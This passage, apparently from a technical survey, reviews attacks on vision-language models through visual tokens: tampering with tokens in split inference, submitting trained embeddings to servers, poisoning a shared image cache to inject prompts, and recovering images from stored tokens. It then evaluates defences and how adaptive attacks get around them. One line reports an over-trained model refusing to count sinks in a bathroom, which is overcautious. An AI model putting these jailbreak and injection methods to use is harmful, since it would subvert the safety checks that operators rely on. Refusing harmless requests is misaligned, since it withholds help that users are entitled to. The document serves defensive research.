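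The search for the best tokens is more interesting as a method, because it needs nothing but the intercepted tokens. Let $V$ be the matrix of $n$ tokens $v_i$, and let $w_i$ be how far to reverse token $i$, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully reversed). The attacker solves

$$\max_{w \in [0,1]^n} \; \|A(\tilde V) - A(V)\|^2 - \lambda \sum_i w_i \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\sum_j \|v_j\|^2}$$

with

$$\tilde v_i = (1 - 2w_i)\,v_i, \qquad A(V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

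and a limit on the sum of the weights. $A$ imitates attention, the operation through which tokens influence one another, but leaves out everything the real model has learned. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages the search from picking tokens just because they are long. The attacker then fully reverses the tokens with the highest weights.

In most cases, the search lowered scores by at most a few points more than random choice did. The big exception is InternVL3.5-38B on HallusionBench, where accuracy fell to 52.31%, compared with 73.40% for random reversal. On the other three benchmarks, the search changed this model's score by at most 1.2 points. The researchers don't report repeated runs, so it's hard to tell whether the exception is a real weakness.

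InternVL's resistance also depends on the attack. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, InternVL3.5-38B scored 86.6% without an attack, 82.3% with a tenth of its tokens reversed, 58.3% with half reversed and 0.6% with all reversed. Shuffling all the tokens flips the ranking, with InternVL3.5-38B scoring 26.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scoring 78.7%, not far below its usual 84.0%. Perhaps Qwen's tokens carry more information about where they belong in the picture. The researchers attribute the differences to architecture but don't identify the feature responsible.

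### What an interceptor would need to steer the answer

None of these changes trains the tokens towards a chosen output. The objective above contains no target text, and any change in the model's answer counts as success. The experiment is evidence that an interceptor can disrupt a model's answers, but it does not show how well an interceptor could control them.

An attacker could most simply control the model's output by sending the tokens of a different picture. This requires only a copy of the encoder and projector, which every device in the system contains. If the substitute has the same number of tokens, the server has no obvious way to detect the swap, and the model should describe the wrong picture as fluently as the right one. An interceptor could copy the other picture's tokens exactly, whereas TokRA could only approximate them within a pixel budget.

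An attacker needs trained tokens to get an answer that no picture would produce, and the study assumes the attacker lacks the gradients to train them. However, all six models it tested are public, so an interceptor who recognised the model could download a copy and train tokens on it.

Time might constrain the attacker. The researchers estimate that sending the 1,225 visual tokens of an average OCRBench image for Qwen2.5-VL-3B takes about 1.7 seconds over 5G and 6.1 seconds over 4G. Their search and reversal add an unnoticeable 0.04 seconds. Training tokens for each request would probably take much longer, but the attacker could prepare universal tokens in advance. Schwinn and colleagues' universal vectors worked on most new requests to Llama 2 and Vicuna, though nobody has tested such vectors in a split system.

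An interceptor of this kind might not need to alter the visual tokens, because the device sends the user's question with them and the attacker could rewrite that instead. The researchers leave the text unchanged because they expect changes to it to be easier to detect. Both attacks depend on a connection that the attacker can read and alter, which ordinary encryption is meant to prevent.

### Servers that accept embeddings from users

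Some servers accept embeddings directly from users, so an attacker doesn't need to intercept them. vLLM accepts image embeddings through its web interface and in local programs. For LLaVA-1.5, the user sends the same matrix $Z$ that a latent-space attack trains. For Qwen3-VL, the user must also send the DeepStack features, and so controls all four places where the image enters the language model.

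vLLM has a similar feature for text. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, users can place vectors in any message of a conversation, before, after or between pieces of ordinary text. That includes the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions.

Both features are off by default. The developers say a matrix of the wrong shape may crash the program, so they advise operators to turn the features on only for trusted users. They don't discuss what a correctly shaped matrix could make the model do.

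NVIDIA supports prompt embeddings in NIM and Dynamo, two of its products for serving models. Its *Prompt Embeddings* guide for NIM recommends them for privacy and security, because a customer can convert sensitive text into vectors before sending it. According to the *Prompt Embeddings* guide for Dynamo, Dynamo checks the encoding and size of what it receives and then skips the step that turns words into vectors. Trained vectors of the right size would presumably pass those checks. Dynamo also rejects all media, including image embeddings, unless the operator has enabled them. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* presents this as a precaution against data from untrusted sources.

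Some servers accept embeddings, contrary to the objection that nobody can submit them. But the person submitting them is usually the user, who could jailbreak a public model on their own computer. Submitting trained tokens to someone else's server makes more sense if the operator has a private fine-tuned version of the model, or screens requests with only a text filter, since a matrix of vectors contains no words to check.

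For prompt injection, an application would also have to accept embeddings from a third party and pass them to the model during the victim's conversation. None of these guides describes an application that does this with content from strangers.

### Software flaws in the same feature

The published security records for vLLM's embedding inputs concern software flaws. The oldest flaw dates from version 0.5.5, when the developers added image embeddings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) reports that until version 0.11.1, a user could crash the program by sending embeddings of the wrong width, even when the model wasn't meant to accept embeddings. vLLM's *DoS via incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026) lists version 0.14.0 as the patched version. The earlier fix had only added a setting to turn the feature on or off. This suggests that multimodal servers running the affected versions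 accepted image embeddings from anyone who could send them a request.

A more serious flaw affected prompt embeddings. vLLM loaded the user's data without enough checks, so a malformed matrix could make it write outside the memory reserved for the data. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), this could crash the server and might also let an attacker run their own code on it. The first fix only turned the feature off by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), and until version 0.13.0 similar malformed data could still crash servers that had the feature on.

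The malformed data causes damage while the server is unpacking or placing it, regardless of what the language model has learned, so these flaws are unrelated to steering a model. Trained visual tokens are well-formed, so a patch that rejects malformed matrices will let them through. The suggested workarounds are a little more useful against steering because they restrict who can send embeddings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) recommends requiring an API key to keep out untrusted users, or banning all inputs except text, which it says would defeat the purpose of a multimodal model.

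The records for the two 2025 flaws include assessments from 24 November 2025 that list no exploitation. At least one of these assessments is by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. None of the guides, advisories or studies of token tampering documents a real incident in which someone altered a model's visual tokens.

### Tokens inside an operator's own network

Large services increasingly have a reason to split the model even when no phone is involved. Vision encoders are small compared with language models, so an operator can save money by running the two on separate machines and adding more of either kind as needed. vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder* describes a setup in which one copy of the program encodes images, another runs the language model, and a shared remote cache lets any machine fetch existing embeddings. Dynamo also caches the encoder's output so that it can be reused when an image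 appears again (NVIDIA's *Embedding Cache*).

Here an attacker would first have to get into the operator's network, where they might find little protection. vLLM's *Security* guide describes traffic between machines as insecure by default and tells operators to put it on an isolated network. The current version adds that an API key protects only some of the server's web addresses (vLLM).

Isolation can also fail by accident. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a vLLM service that was supposed to listen only on a private network but listened on all of the machine's networks. The flaw affected only one unusual configuration. The service carried the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text and images the model has already processed, so the exposed data wasn't visual tokens as such.

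An attacker might also be able to exploit a shared cache without breaking in. vLLM normally identifies a cached image by a hash of its content, so different images get different entries. It also lets users supply their own identifier and reuse the entry later without sending the image again. In the developers' examples, the identifier is sometimes just the image's web address. If several customers shared one cache and nothing kept their identifiers separate, one customer could store trained embeddings under the address of a popular image, and another who asked about that image might get those embeddings instead. This would be a prompt injection through visual tokens by someone who had no access to the victim's conversation. Whether it would work depends on how the operator separates customers, and the documentation doesn't report a test of it.

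### Reading pictures back from stored tokens

An attacker who can only read visual tokens can't steer the model, but may learn what was in the picture. Zhou, Wu and Jiang tested this on stored or transmitted tokens in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026). Their attacker collects images similar to the victim's, computes their tokens, and trains a decoder to turn tokens back into images. A second network finds the regions likely to contain text, and a third reads them.

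The pictures were synthetic documents, each with a random five-character access code. The table shows how many codes from new pages the attacker read exactly, in a small test and in a larger one:

| Model | Vision encoder | Small test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | No | 21 of 24 | 42 of 48 |
| Fuyu | No | 22 of 24 | 46 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 24 | 0 of 48 |
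| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Not tested | 0 of 48 |

With the encoder-based models, the attacker could almost always find the code on the page but never read all of it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder acts as a privacy boundary, because it replaces the fine detail of the pixels with a more abstract description.

They also looked for the property that makes Gemma4's tokens so readable. Averaging neighbouring tokens stopped the attacker from recovering any code exactly, but compressing each token while keeping all the positions did not. Horizontal detail mattered most, since letters follow one another in that direction. Adding noise to the tokens or rounding their values also failed to stop the attack. The key-value cache from Gemma4's first layer leaked image structure too, so deleting only the visual tokens wouldn't be enough.

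The results for Gemma4 and Fuyu are convincing, but the case for treating visual tokens as a privacy boundary is much weaker. In the token manipulation experiments, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86.6% and 84.0% on OCRBench when their tokens were left unaltered. These language models receive only visual tokens from a picture, so the tokens must contain most of its text. Someone who stole the tokens could feed them to the same model and ask what the document says.

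Zhou and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the attacker doesn't have the model's weights, but the weights of all three encoder-based models in their table are public. The zeros measure only what a decoder could learn from at most 192 training pages, so they don't show that the text is gone. An operator should treat stored visual tokens as no less sensitive than the picture, whether or not the model has an encoder.

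The same problem affects NVIDIA's advice to send prompt embeddings for privacy. The example program in the NIM guide looks up each token of the prompt in the model's embedding table and sends the matching rows. Anyone who has the table, which is public for the Llama model in the example, can match each row to its entry and recover the prompt exactly. Protecting the prompt would require a further transformation of the vectors.

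### Visual tokens that a model generates itself

Some recent models produce visual tokens of their own while they reason. When such a model reaches a start marker, it stops choosing words and feeds its internal state back in as the next input. It does this for a fixed number of steps, typically 6 to 12, then returns to writing text. Developers hope these steps will represent something helpful, such as a close-up of part of the image, so they train the model to generate tokens close to reference tokens, usually computed from a real close-up. An attacker who could disturb this process might be able to change the model's conclusion.

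So far the models hardly seem to use these tokens. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens in four models with zeros, random noise or tokens from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. On two tests of visual perception, each model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy with at least one replacement. Supplying reference tokens, which contain the close-up that the model's own tokens were supposed to represent, didn't consistently help.

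Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found much the same. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the model LVR answered 72% of questions correctly with its own latent tokens. It also scored 72% when those tokens were replaced with ones it had generated from an adversarial image, or with zeros. When Chen and colleagues attacked the pixels with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.33%. With the clean image's latent tokens put back, it was zero. The pixel attack therefore changed the answers without going through the latent tokens, probably by changing which answer the model was most likely to give before latent reasoning began.

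These results suggest, but don't prove, that the tokens give an attacker little influence over a model at present. One harmless replacement is enough to show that a model doesn't need its latent tokens, but ruling out an attack would require *every* replacement to be harmless, and some weren't. In Chen and colleagues' test, setting the tokens to zero lowered the accuracy of the model Monet on V\* from 70% to 62%. In Viveiros and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the accuracy of Monet at an earlier training stage from 76% to 41% on another set of questions.

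Neither group trained the replacement tokens towards a chosen answer. A model may ignore uninformative vectors in these positions but still respond to optimized ones, given that a single trained vector made Vicuna comply with most harmful requests. In practice, a user normally cannot write to these tokens because the model generates them on the server.

The lack of influence may also be temporary. Viveiros and colleagues trace it partly to the training data. A close-up adds nothing that isn't already in the original image, so training does little to make the model rely on the latent tokens. To test this, they trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the reference tokens came from a picture showing the rotation. The model solved 86% of new puzzles with those tokens and 30% with tokens from the wrong picture. When the tokens were replaced with zeros, it solved 25%,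 the same as guessing.

A model can therefore learn to depend on latent visual tokens, so that changing them changes its answers. But when this model had to generate the tokens itself, it solved only 33% of the puzzles. Its tokens were nearly the same for every puzzle (average cosine similarity 0.98), so an attacker who replaced them could have lowered its accuracy only slightly. If developers make the generated tokens as informative as the reference ones, tampering with them could do far more damage.

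## Trials of defences

Defences applied to the image, the encoder or the projector may weaken an adversarial picture, but they cannot stop an attacker who writes visual tokens directly, because those tokens bypass all three. Against that attacker, an operator can only check or alter the tokens, change the language model, or control who can deliver tokens to it.

### Cleaning the image and hardening the encoder

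DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the attacker's pattern too. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Localize and Neutralize* on images trained to make three models leak private information, print a watermark or ignore the user's question. The images succeeded 91–100% of the time on average without a defence and never after purification. However, purification increased the time per answer from 3.3 to 7.2 seconds and damaged writing in the pictures. When asked for the combined price of two wines on a list, the model answered $233.98 after purification instead of $249.98.

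Applying strong random transformations to the image takes less computation than hardening the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that these transformations raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders. Their attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could train an image that still works after being transformed. UltraBreak already does something similar by shifting, rotating and resizing its image during the search.

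The same paper is mainly about hardened encoders. Developers of earlier ones kept the features close to those of the original CLIP so that the new encoder would fit an existing model. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction and trained LLaVA to use encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial images with captions, at web scale. Under strong attacks, these encoders improved captions by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, and accuracy on questions about images by 11.7%, compared with the earlier encoders.

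They then trained the whole model on adversarial images by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta, t) \Big]$$

The inner problem finds the pixel change that most damages the correct answer $y$, and the outer one updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives that answer. This training added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% accuracy. It made a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images, so it seems to need to start from a robust encoder. The hardened models also produced much less toxic text under image jailbreaks, although they weren't trained against jailbreaks.

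A robust encoder should not help against an attacker who sets the visual tokens directly. It weakens pixel attacks by changing $J$, which measures how the tokens respond to the pixels. An attacker who sets the tokens doesn't need $J$ and can follow $\nabla_Z L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the tokens. That gradient depends on the language model, which a new encoder alone doesn't protect.

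### Training the language model against free vectors

SafeMLLM, the defence of Yin and colleagues, works on the language model. Each round begins with the attack step, which trains fresh vectors $P^h$ and $P^t$ around a few harmful requests $x_n$. Then the roles reverse. The vectors stay fixed, and the training updates the weights to favour the refusal $r_n$ over the compliant opening $c_n$ by lowering

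$$L_{\text{def}} = -\sum_n \Big[ \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) + \lambda \log \sigma\big( \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) \big) \Big]$$

The first term makes the refusal likely even with the adversarial vectors in place, and the second makes it more likely than the compliant opening. The same update includes ordinary questions about images with their correct answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The next round starts by training new vectors against the updated weights.

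The training changed the projector and the language model through a small set of added weights and left the encoder unchanged. It used 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary image-question pairs, and took about four hours on one GPU.

Yin and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They compared SafeMLLM with two methods that train only the language model, before the vision encoder is attached. R2D2 trains against adversarial text, and CAT is the training on continuous attacks that Xhonneux described. These are the average attack success rates over the six models, in per cent:

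| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image trained on compliant openings | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Image trained on toxic sentences (Qi and colleagues' method) | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Trained text suffix (GCG) | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Text rewritten by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Picture of the words (FigStep) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
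| Generated picture with a caption (MM-SafetyBench) | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

CAT's results varied a lot between models. On the two LLaVA models, it reduced the first attack's success rate to 6.5% on average, not far from SafeMLLM's 3.0%, even though CAT was trained without images. On the larger MiniGPT-4, the attack still succeeded half the time.

Another comparison, on LLaVA only, helps to separate two possible reasons why images weaken refusals. VLGuard fine-tunes a model on harmful pictures and questions with safe replies, but doesn't train it against an optimizer. It reduced FigStep's success rate to 2% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger. The image trained on compliant openings still succeeded 36% of the time on the larger model and 88% on the smaller, where it had succeeded 75% of the time before the fine-tuning. More safety examples with images therefore protected the models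 against ordinary pictures, but optimized images still often succeeded.

### What SafeMLLM costs, and what it has yet to face

On MM-Vet, a broad test of 217 questions about images, the overall score rose slightly on five of the six models and fell from 29.8 to 29.1 on the sixth. But the subscore for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5 on InstructBLIP-7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 on MiniGPT-4-13B, though each subscore depends on only part of a small test.

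The ordinary questions in the training were essential to keeping the model helpful. Without them, GPT-4-turbo rated the helpfulness of MiniGPT-4-13B at 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, instead of 6.8. One model trained without them refused, for safety reasons, to say how many sinks were in a bathroom. The published tests of usefulness contain everyday questions about pictures, so they don't measure how often the finished model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

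The attackers had the defended model's weights, and Yin and colleagues reran the white-box attacks on each defended model, but they kept the attacks' original objectives and settings. Each image also had to work on a whole set of requests, so one failed search counted as a success for the defence on every request in the set. The zeros in the table therefore represent far fewer independent failures than there were requests. A stronger test would train an image for each request, restart the search several times, vary the target phrase and check the responses during the search.

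None of the six attacks writes vectors into the model. The closest evidence comes from the later training rounds on two of the models, where the refusal remained likely after the attack step had trained new vectors. Those attacks were short and used eight vectors on each side and requests from the training set, whereas an attacker who writes to LLaVA's input can train 576 visual tokens. Yin and colleagues also found that training against larger blocks helped only up to a point. Blocks of 64 vectors made the finished model less robust than blocks of moderate size, and they think this is because so many vectors made the training too difficult.

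### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training resembles SafeMLLM, but the simulated attacker changes the model's internal representations at several layers. The version that Yin and colleagues built for LLaVA was slower than SafeMLLM and stopped slightly fewer image attacks. A visual-token attacker controls only the input, so later layers can reach only the states that some input produces. Part of the training may therefore address attacks that nobody can carry out, although in principle it prepares a model better for attackers who can change its internal representations directly.

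Circuit breakers are trained without a simulated attacker. They disrupt the internal representations behind a harmful answer, which should work whatever input produced them. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) and report that it also let a LLaVA-NeXT model withstand adversarial images. However, Schwinn and Geisler's stronger embedding attacks broke the defence in text-only models on every request, when an attack counted as successful if any response generated during it was harmful. SafeMLLM's near-zero attack success rates were measured against attacks that were not adapted to it, so they could be just as fragile.

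In 2026, unrestricted attacks on a prompt's vectors still broke essentially every defence tested in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that more training may not solve the problem, because almost any choice of weights leaves some input that produces a given final-layer output. The theorem doesn't strictly cover an attacker who controls only the visual tokens, but it does suggest that this kind of defence makes harmful inputs harder to find without eliminating them.

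Making the attack harder can still be worthwhile when a service accepts embeddings but keeps its weights private, because the attacker gets no gradients and may have only a limited number of tries. On an open model, anyone able to run the token attack could also remove the defence by fine-tuning.

### Masking the tokens that an attack depends on

A defence that acts on visual tokens applies whether they came from an image or from an attacker. Zhang, Ma and colleagues first asked how many tokens an adversarial image needs. They took an image trained to make Qwen2-VL print a chosen sentence, set a short run of its visual tokens to zero, and moved this window along the sequence. This made no difference in most positions, but the attack failed when the window was in one of a few narrow ranges.

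Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for those critical tokens in each new input. Let $h_1$ be the language model's last hidden state before it writes the first word. The score of visual token $z_j$ is

$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{z_j} \|h_1\| \big\|$$

which measures how strongly a small change to the token would change the length of $h_1$. The defence sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero and then lets the model answer. This added 0.2 seconds to an average answer.

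A more obvious score would use the probability of the first word, but this fails when the attack and the normal answer begin with the same word, because that word then gives little information about what follows. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that their score puts the tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the whole target sentence. The proof relies mostly on the assumption that the direction in $h_1$ that matters most for the rest of the sentence is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself. In the experiment on answers with the same first word, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded with their score, compared with 30.9% with the first-word score.

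The defence worked very well against attacks not designed to evade it. In one set of tests, the success rate of jailbreak images fell from 68–97% to 1% or less. In another, which used images made by two other optimizers, it fell from 80–97% to 1–6%. The defence was weaker against three attacks that also change the text, which still succeeded 10–25% of the time.

The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. One adaptive attack penalised high scores on the tokens about to be masked, which encourages the image to spread its influence more widely. The other applied the masking at every step, so the search had to find an image that worked without its most influential tokens. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

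| Pixel budget | No defence | Masking, ordinary attack | Masking, influence spread out | Masking applied during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 19.1 |
| 64/256 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 31.8 |

With the larger budget, the better adaptive attack kept almost half of its original success. A third attempt replaced the masking with a smooth approximation, and its loss hardly fell after 10,000 steps. As with other failed searches, this failure may be due more to the optimizer than to the defence.

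Nobody tried writing the tokens directly, but these results set a minimum success rate for such an attack. An attacker who can write tokens can copy those of the adaptive images, and the masking would treat the copies the same way. The best token attack on that model must therefore succeed on at least 31.8% of the same requests. It could probably do much better, since it has no pixel budget and can spread its influence over all the tokens far more freely.

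The defence also lowered scores on two benchmarks, although the paper's main text reports virtually no loss of ability. An appendix shows a fall from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, a test of finding tiny objects in large pictures, fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

### Pruning tokens inside the language model

Some defences act after the language model has partly processed the tokens. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, first looked for the layers where harmful inputs take effect. They removed the hidden states of the harmful picture or text from two to four consecutive layers at a time and measured how often the attack still worked. Removing them from the most sensitive layers, such as the eighth and ninth of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32, cut the attack's success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%.

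That figure comes from the diagnosis, not from the finished defence. Many of these attacks put the harmful request in the picture, so one possible explanation is that a model that can't use the picture in the layers where it normally would may never receive the request.

SafePTR is more selective about which tokens it removes. It adds an instruction to answer safely, compares each token in the sensitive layers with the hidden states of that instruction, and drops the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of text tokens that differ most. After those layers, it restores the dropped tokens using states from a parallel run without pruning, so that later layers can still use the details.

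On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this defence reduced FigStep's success rate from 51.0% to 1.6% and MM-SafetyBench's from 52.3% to 1.2%. Success rates fell similarly on MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL2, and the highest remaining average was 8.0%. Pruning alone lowered LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a measure of usefulness, from 30.3 to 24.5, but adding the restoration step raised it to 32.3.

Chen and colleagues attribute the attacks to a tiny share of harmful tokens, less than 1% on LLaVA. Their results at different pruning rates don't fit this explanation well. Dropping 2.5% of the tokens left FigStep's success rate at 39.4%, while dropping 5% reduced it to 4.2%. Either the pruning method misses many of the harmful tokens at the lower rate, or the harmful meaning is spread across more tokens than the count suggests.

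The main experiments use pictures of words, generated pictures and written jailbreaks, sometimes paired with random noise. None of these images was trained with the model's gradients, so none was trained to evade the pruning. An attacker who trains visual tokens could add a loss term that keeps the tokens' hidden states close to the safety instruction in the two layers where pruning takes place, and the pruning would then remove other tokens.

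### Pruning outliers, and turning the pruning against the model

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, start from the distance hypothesis, the idea that visual tokens weaken refusals because they are unlike text. They remove the visual tokens that seem least related to the text at a middle layer. If $a_{ij}$ is the average attention that text token $i$ pays to visual token $j$, their distance is

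$$D_j = \min_i \,(-a_{ij}) = -\max_i a_{ij}$$

taken over the second half of the text. The pruned tokens are therefore the ones that no word in that half attends to strongly. This is a distance only in a loose sense, although a separate check found that the pruned tokens also pointed in less similar directions to the text.

The pruning raised the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% on LLaVA-OneVision. Four compression methods designed to save computation raised Qwen's rate to 22.7% at most. By a broader measure that counts harmless answers as well as refusals, about half of Qwen's replies were still harmful after the pruning. Its score on OCRBench, which tests how well models read text in images, fell from 861 to 753 out of 1,000.

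Gu and colleagues also tested adversarial images, but trained them on the older Qwen2-VL. Even without a defence, Qwen2.5-VL refused more than 90% of requests that used these images, which left little room for improvement. With the defence, refusals rose to 97–99%.

Six months earlier, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, that compressing visual tokens makes models easier to attack. The methods they studied also rank tokens by the attention they receive from the text, and they found that even random noise in the image scrambles the ranking. Compressing a noisy image using the clean image's ranking restored most of the lost accuracy, so the damage came mainly from keeping the wrong tokens, and much less from noise in the tokens that remained.

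One attack targets models that compress images by discarding the regions they rank as least important. It alters only those regions, erasing their useful content, reversing their order among themselves and moving them above the important regions in the ranking. Without compression, the model can still use the unaltered regions and usually answers correctly. With compression, it discards them. The share of normal performance that survived the attack was on average 48 percentage points lower with compression than without it. For earlier attacks, the difference was 2 points. An operator who tests images with compression turned off could therefore miss the problem.

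Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Gu and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, mostly with pictures not designed to defeat the pruning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used pictures designed to defeat it and counted correct answers to harmless questions. Pruning can remove tokens that interfere with refusal on ordinary inputs and still give an attacker a new target.

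The January attack may also make the July defence counterproductive. When Gu and colleagues pruned the tokens most closely related to the text instead of the least, Qwen2.5-VL became less safe than with no pruning. An attacker who reversed the ranking could make the defence prune those same tokens. The defence may be harder to manipulate because it ranks tokens in a middle layer, while the earlier study's noise experiments pruned at the second. Running the January attack against the July defence and measuring refusals would be an easy test. An attacker who writes the tokens directly could set their ranking more easily than one who has to work through pixels.

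### Trained vectors that protect

An operator can use a soft prompt for the opposite purpose. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, noticed that models sometimes comply with a harmful request at first and then, later in the same reply, point out the danger. They trained a few vectors to bring that moment forward. With $q$ for a harmful request, $c$ for the beginning of a harmful reply, $P$ for the protective vectors and $r$ for a refusal, they minimized

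$$-\log p(r \mid [q; c; P])$$

with the model's weights frozen. This is almost the attack of Schwinn and colleagues with the target reversed, except that the vectors follow the start of the reply. A second term trains the model to carry on normally when the request is harmless.

A small classifier reads the model's hidden state at regular intervals during a reply and estimates whether the text is becoming harmful. If so, the system inserts the vectors. Tang and colleagues report much lower attack success on three sets of harmful requests and on adversarial images, with little loss of usefulness.

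These vectors have an advantage against written tokens because of their position. The operator can insert the reminder after any user input, so if an attack only secures a compliant opening, the reminder would appear a few words later. But the attacker's tokens remain in the context and continue to influence every word. An attacker with access to the gradients could train them to avoid triggering the classifier, or to make the model comply even after the reminder. The described image attack does not train its tokens for either purpose.

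### Protecting the channel

In split inference, authentication can detect changes to visual tokens without recognising the attack. The device can compute a short code from the tokens and a secret key it shares with the server. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the tokens if the codes differ. An interceptor who reverses, shuffles or replaces tokens can't produce a matching code without the key. Ordinary encrypted connections already include a check like this. The code should also cover the user's question and a number that changes with each message, or an interceptor could attach valid tokens to a different question or resend old ones.

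An authentication code should stop the token manipulation attacks on split systems, although the experiments on those attacks didn't include one. The protection doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so there is less to measure than for the other defences. The code identifies the sender but doesn't check the content of the tokens. A user who controls the device also controls the key and can send trained tokens with a valid code.

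The server could check the tokens themselves by also requesting the image and encoding it again. That would catch almost any trained token, but it gives up the savings that motivated the split and any privacy gained by keeping the image on the device. Checking a random sample would take less work and would eventually catch a persistent attacker, though perhaps only after a successful jailbreak. The comparison would also have to tolerate small numerical differences between devices, which would let an attacker make small changes to the tokens undetected.

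A defence could also check whether the projector could have produced each token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, freely trained tokens would almost certainly fail this check, because the projector can produce few of the possible vectors. But an attacker could instead train the encoder's features and run them through the projector, as Pan and colleagues did on diffusion models. The resulting tokens would pass, as would tokens copied from another picture. Checking the tokens' length or range would be an even weaker defence.

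### Which defences cover which routes

In the table, "tested" refers to published experiments and "inferred" to reasoning from where the defence acts. The third column covers a user who trains tokens for a jailbreak, and the last column covers an interceptor who replaces the tokens with those of another picture. A dash means there is too little evidence for either label.

| Defence | Pictures of harmful requests | Trained images | Trained tokens written by a user | Tokens replaced in transit |
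|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | – | Tested: stops them, but damages text | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect |
| Robust encoder | – | Tested: helps | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect |
| Gradient Token Masking | – | Tested: strong, but up to 32% succeed if the attacker adapts | Inferred: no better than against adaptive images | Inferred: no effect |
| SafePTR | Tested: strong | – | Inferred: weak if the attacker adapts | Inferred: no effect |
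| Pruning of outlying tokens | Tested: modest | Tested only with images from another model: small gain | Inferred: weak if the attacker adapts | Inferred: no effect |
| SafeMLLM | Tested: strong | Tested: strong, without adapted attacks | Inferred: partial | Inferred: no effect |
| Circuit breakers | – | Tested: withstood them | Tested on text-only models: fails | Inferred: no effect |
| Safety Reminder | Tested: helps | Tested: helps | Inferred: partial | Inferred: no effect |
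| Authentication of tokens | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect if the user holds the key | Inferred: stops it |
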